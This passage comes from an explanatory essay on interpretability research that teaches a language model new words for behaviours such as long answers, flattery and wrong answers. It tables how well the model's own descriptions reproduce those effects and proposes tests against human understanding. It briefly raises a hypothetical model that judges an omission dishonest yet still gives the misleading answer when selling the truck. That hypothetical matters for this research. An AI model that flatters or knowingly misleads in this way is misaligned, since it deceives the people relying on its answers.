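The researchers tested other descriptions the same way, by replacing the new word with each description and measuring how much of the gap it closed. The long descriptions are another model's summaries of Gemma's output about each word.

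| What the new word stood for | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

A score above 100% means the model went further than its training examples. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, Hewitt says nobody yet knows when such self-descriptions work.

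A high score also doesn't prove that a description means the same as the word. The long description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or characters, or to be confused and unhelpful. A model that follows these instructions will give very bad answers, which explains the 127%. But a clear, confident answer can also be factually wrong, and someone reading the description wouldn't expect an answer like that.

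This test only compares the effects of two expressions on a model. To find out whether people and the model share a meaning, researchers would also have to test people. They could teach the word to a group of people with the same examples, then ask both the people and the model whether it applies to new cases. The standard would be the human ceiling, as in the test for whether a feature means the same as "truck".

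The new cases should include some where likely misunderstandings of the word would give different results. For the wrong-answer word, researchers could include fluent falsehoods and strings of random letters. For "honest", they could include true answers that leave out something important, such as the truck seller's. They should also test the word in combinations such as "honest but brief". Finally, they should check how the model acts on the word as well as how it classifies examples, because a model could label the truck seller's answer dishonest and still give the same answer when asked to sell the truck.
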